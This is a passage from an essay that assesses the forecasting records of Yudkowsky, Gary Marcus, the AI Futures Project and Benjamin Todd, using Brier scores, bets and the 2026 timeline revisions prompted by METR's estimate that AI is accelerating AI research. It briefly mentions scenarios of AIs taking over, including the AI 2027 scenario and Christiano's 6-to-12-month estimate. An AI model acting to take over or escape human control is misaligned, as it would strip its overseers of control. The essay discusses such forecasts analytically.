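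Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made a more ambitious reply. He thought Yudkowsky had proved to be one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and that anyone who does pioneering work will have some failures. He argued that people with fewer failures have mostly avoided making big claims. He also pointed out that many people concerned about AI had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which he considered better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

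The argument about researchers who choose hard problems applies to Yudkowsky. He asked what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people, at a time when few others took the question seriously, and this is evidence of ability. His failed predictions are still evidence against his ability, though weaker than they would be on easy questions. Other people's agreement with him is also less independent than it seems, because many of them learned about the subject from his writing.

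Garfinkel answered that Ngo was defending a different claim, since someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving reliable probabilities. He added that people already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether it was closer to 5% or 99%. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but suggested correcting for this and still giving the corrected view a lot of weight, because few people have a coherent view of the whole problem.

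Ngo illustrated the correction with a project that is worth funding only if a few of Yudkowsky's main claims are true. Yudkowsky might consider these claims 90% likely, while Ngo considers them 10% likely. Someone who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate will think the project nine times as valuable as Ngo does. If she instead halves his estimate to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight, with the other 70% on Ngo's estimate, she gets 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%. The project now seems only about twice as valuable as it does to Ngo, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties in deciding what to fund.

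Another commenter thought the difference could be far larger. A person who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should value preventing a pandemic from wiping out humanity at only a ten-thousandth of what she otherwise would, since it matters only if we survive AI. But this follows only for someone who adopts the estimate completely. If she gives it 30% of the weight and the rest to people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the chance of surviving AI is about 63%, and preventing the pandemic is worth only 30% less than it would be to those people. The numbers become extreme only when a person relies on a single expert, which Garfinkel was warning against.

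Yudkowsky was also about 20 when he made the prediction about nanotechnology, and he has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel still thought the example informative because it resembles Yudkowsky's view of AI. In both cases, he gave much higher odds than most people did that a new technology would soon cause disaster. According to Garfinkel, when Yudkowsky writes about his early mistakes, he mainly explains why he took so long to see that a powerful AI might be dangerous. He had learned something important, since he gave up trying to build such an AI as quickly as possible, but this doesn't show that he had found out why his dates were wrong. That matters because an abandoned belief is weaker evidence about someone's present judgement if they have also corrected whatever led them to it.

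The two sides also disagree about what counts as a prediction. Yudkowsky's most important claims, including that AI would become very powerful and that it would be hard to control, had no probabilities or dates attached, so nobody can give them a Brier score. His supporters still count the claim about AI's power as a success. Ngo thought that forecasting events a year ahead was very different from making claims like these, and that we should mostly use thinkers like Yudkowsky to find out which ideas to take seriously. This is reasonable, but it leaves little reason to rely on a figure close to 100%.

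Yudkowsky made at least one prediction with a number and a date. In 2021 he debated the pace of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected it to be more gradual. Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16% or more, and Christiano later put it at about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Taking Yudkowsky's figure as 16%, his squared error was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, so Yudkowsky did better, though a forecast of 50% would have beaten both. The result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's estimate as on Christiano's, which is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour from a single question.

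### The record of a prominent sceptic

Garfinkel's method would make almost anyone who predicts the future of AI look bad, including people who think others exaggerate its progress. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote Lenat's last paper, is one of the best known. In March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called this "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and by October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important problems.

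Marcus wasn't alone in this. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had expected faster progress than most, gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate was about 2054. When nearly everyone gets a question wrong, we can learn little about any one of them from the error. But someone who calls an outcome pure fantasy seems to give it almost no chance, so this mistake counts more heavily against Marcus than a 7% estimate does against Todd.

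Marcus has had clear successes too. In early 2024 he predicted that several companies would match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and cut their prices, and that nobody would find a reliable way to stop models from making things up. All three predictions came true that year. He also publishes lists of his predictions and grades them afterwards, which few commentators do.

Marcus often predicts that something will not happen within a year or so. Such predictions are usually safe, much as a forecaster who rules out heavy snow every day will nearly always be right, so a high hit rate on them is weak evidence of insight. Yudkowsky's most dramatic predictions were much more likely to fail, so counting errors would favour Marcus even if both men understood AI equally well.

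A bet Gary Marcus made at the end of 2024 is a better test. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, bet him that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. At these stakes, the bet is fair to Brundage only if he has about a 91% chance of winning.

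Marcus also criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses humans at everything. He called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". When its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his own forecast later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the problems should have been clear from the beginning. The authors have since returned their forecast to 2027.

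### Forecasters who changed their dates in 2026

Kokotajlo already had a good record when he wrote *AI 2027*. In 2021, before ChatGPT, he published a long description of what he expected AI to be like in 2026, which Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls "frighteningly accurate". His group, the AI Futures Project, publishes its forecasts several times a year and explains why they have changed.

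Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland first moved their forecasts later. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could outperform the best programmers at AI companies slipped to 2029, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had helped with the original forecast. (A forecaster considers the median date equally likely to be too early or too late.) Lifland's median moved to about 2032. Kokotajlo attributed his change to better forecasting models and slightly slower AI progress than he had expected. In December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

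In 2026 the evidence began to point the other way. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and by July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would keep over all of their human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again, and they wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident".

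Less than three months later they made a much larger change. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

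The group had been forecasting two milestones. The first is an AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and he expected it sooner than any of his colleagues did. In November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027. The second milestone is an AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, and they gave this a 35% to 65% chance before 2028.

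Lifland and his colleagues reached the new dates in two ways. They extended several recent trends, which put the first milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also took their old model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In half of those, the first milestone arrived by about February 2027. The second method deserves less trust because it keeps the assumptions that had made METR's estimate look so unlikely. They looked for what was wrong with the model but couldn't reach firm conclusions, and they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

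This record is mixed when compared with the habits of the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. The group revised often, as accurate forecasters tend to, and gave its reasons. But in about 18 months it moved its forecasts years later and then years earlier, whereas the best forecasters mostly made small changes. It had also become more confident shortly before its biggest surprise. The surprise alone doesn't prove that the model was bad, because an event with a 4% chance happens one time in 25. METR had also seen Anthropic's internal data, which could justify a larger revision than ordinary news would.

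Other people also changed their forecasts. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano, who in 2021 had expected gradual progress, thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months.

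Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, thought many of the people revising their dates should have done so earlier. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their work was speeding up, so forecasters shouldn't have needed METR to confirm it. He thought the new dates were an improvement but worried that some people were now overreacting. He put the chance of the first milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

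Karthik Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR's findings but later had second thoughts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR studied only how much AI was speeding up AI research. An AI that excels at this might still lack the data it needs to master other kinds of work, so METR's findings should not change the minds of people who already doubted that it could make that jump. He also argues that part of the acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments.

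Both critics could be right. The forecasters may have been too slow to believe that AI was speeding up research, and may then have inferred too much from it about everything else. People who record an estimate tend to react too little to what they learn afterwards, as in Falk and Zimmermann's experiment with the peas, but they can still overreact when they eventually change their minds.

The news also bears on Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast that AI would start improving itself, in the basement of a small team that nobody had heard of. By METR's estimate, AI is now doing much to speed up its own development, but this is happening at a company with enormous computing power and many employees, after years of visible progress. Garfinkel's objection to the basement scenario still holds, but the central idea that AI would improve itself looks much better than it did in 2022.

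Todd's record shows most clearly what a forecaster can learn in a short time. In August 2025 he joined a panel that forecast AI progress, and he later compared his forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
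| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours | On track in October 2026 |

On both tests, Todd had expected more than most of the panel. He found two mistakes in his forecasts. First, AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and because he didn't know whether this would last, he had often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This can be sensible, but the forecast will be wrong whichever trend continues. Second, he had misjudged how test scores grow. He came to think of a rise from 10% to 20% as the same size of step as one from 2% to 4%, because both are doublings. Someone who adds two points to 10% would expect only 12%.

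By his own assessment, Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. A few months of forecasts can't show that his judgement improved, because greater optimism could also have made them more accurate during a period of rapid progress. But he identified specific errors within months, while Kahneman took years to do so and Lenat never fully did. Todd had an advantage over both, because his questions had numerical answers that were soon known.

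He also found that superforecasters, who had excellent records on world politics, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. A good track record in one field therefore does not guarantee good forecasts in another, especially when the usual assumption that things will continue much as before fails.

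The AI Futures Project's new forecasts will get a similar test. If AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything before 2028, a member of the group who gave this a 35% chance will have a squared error of 0.42, and one who gave it 65% will have an error of 0.12. If it doesn't, the two scores will swap. The group's forecast for the first milestone assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A slowdown would make that forecast impossible to score, but the group stated this condition beforehand, which is fairer than adding it as an excuse after a failure.
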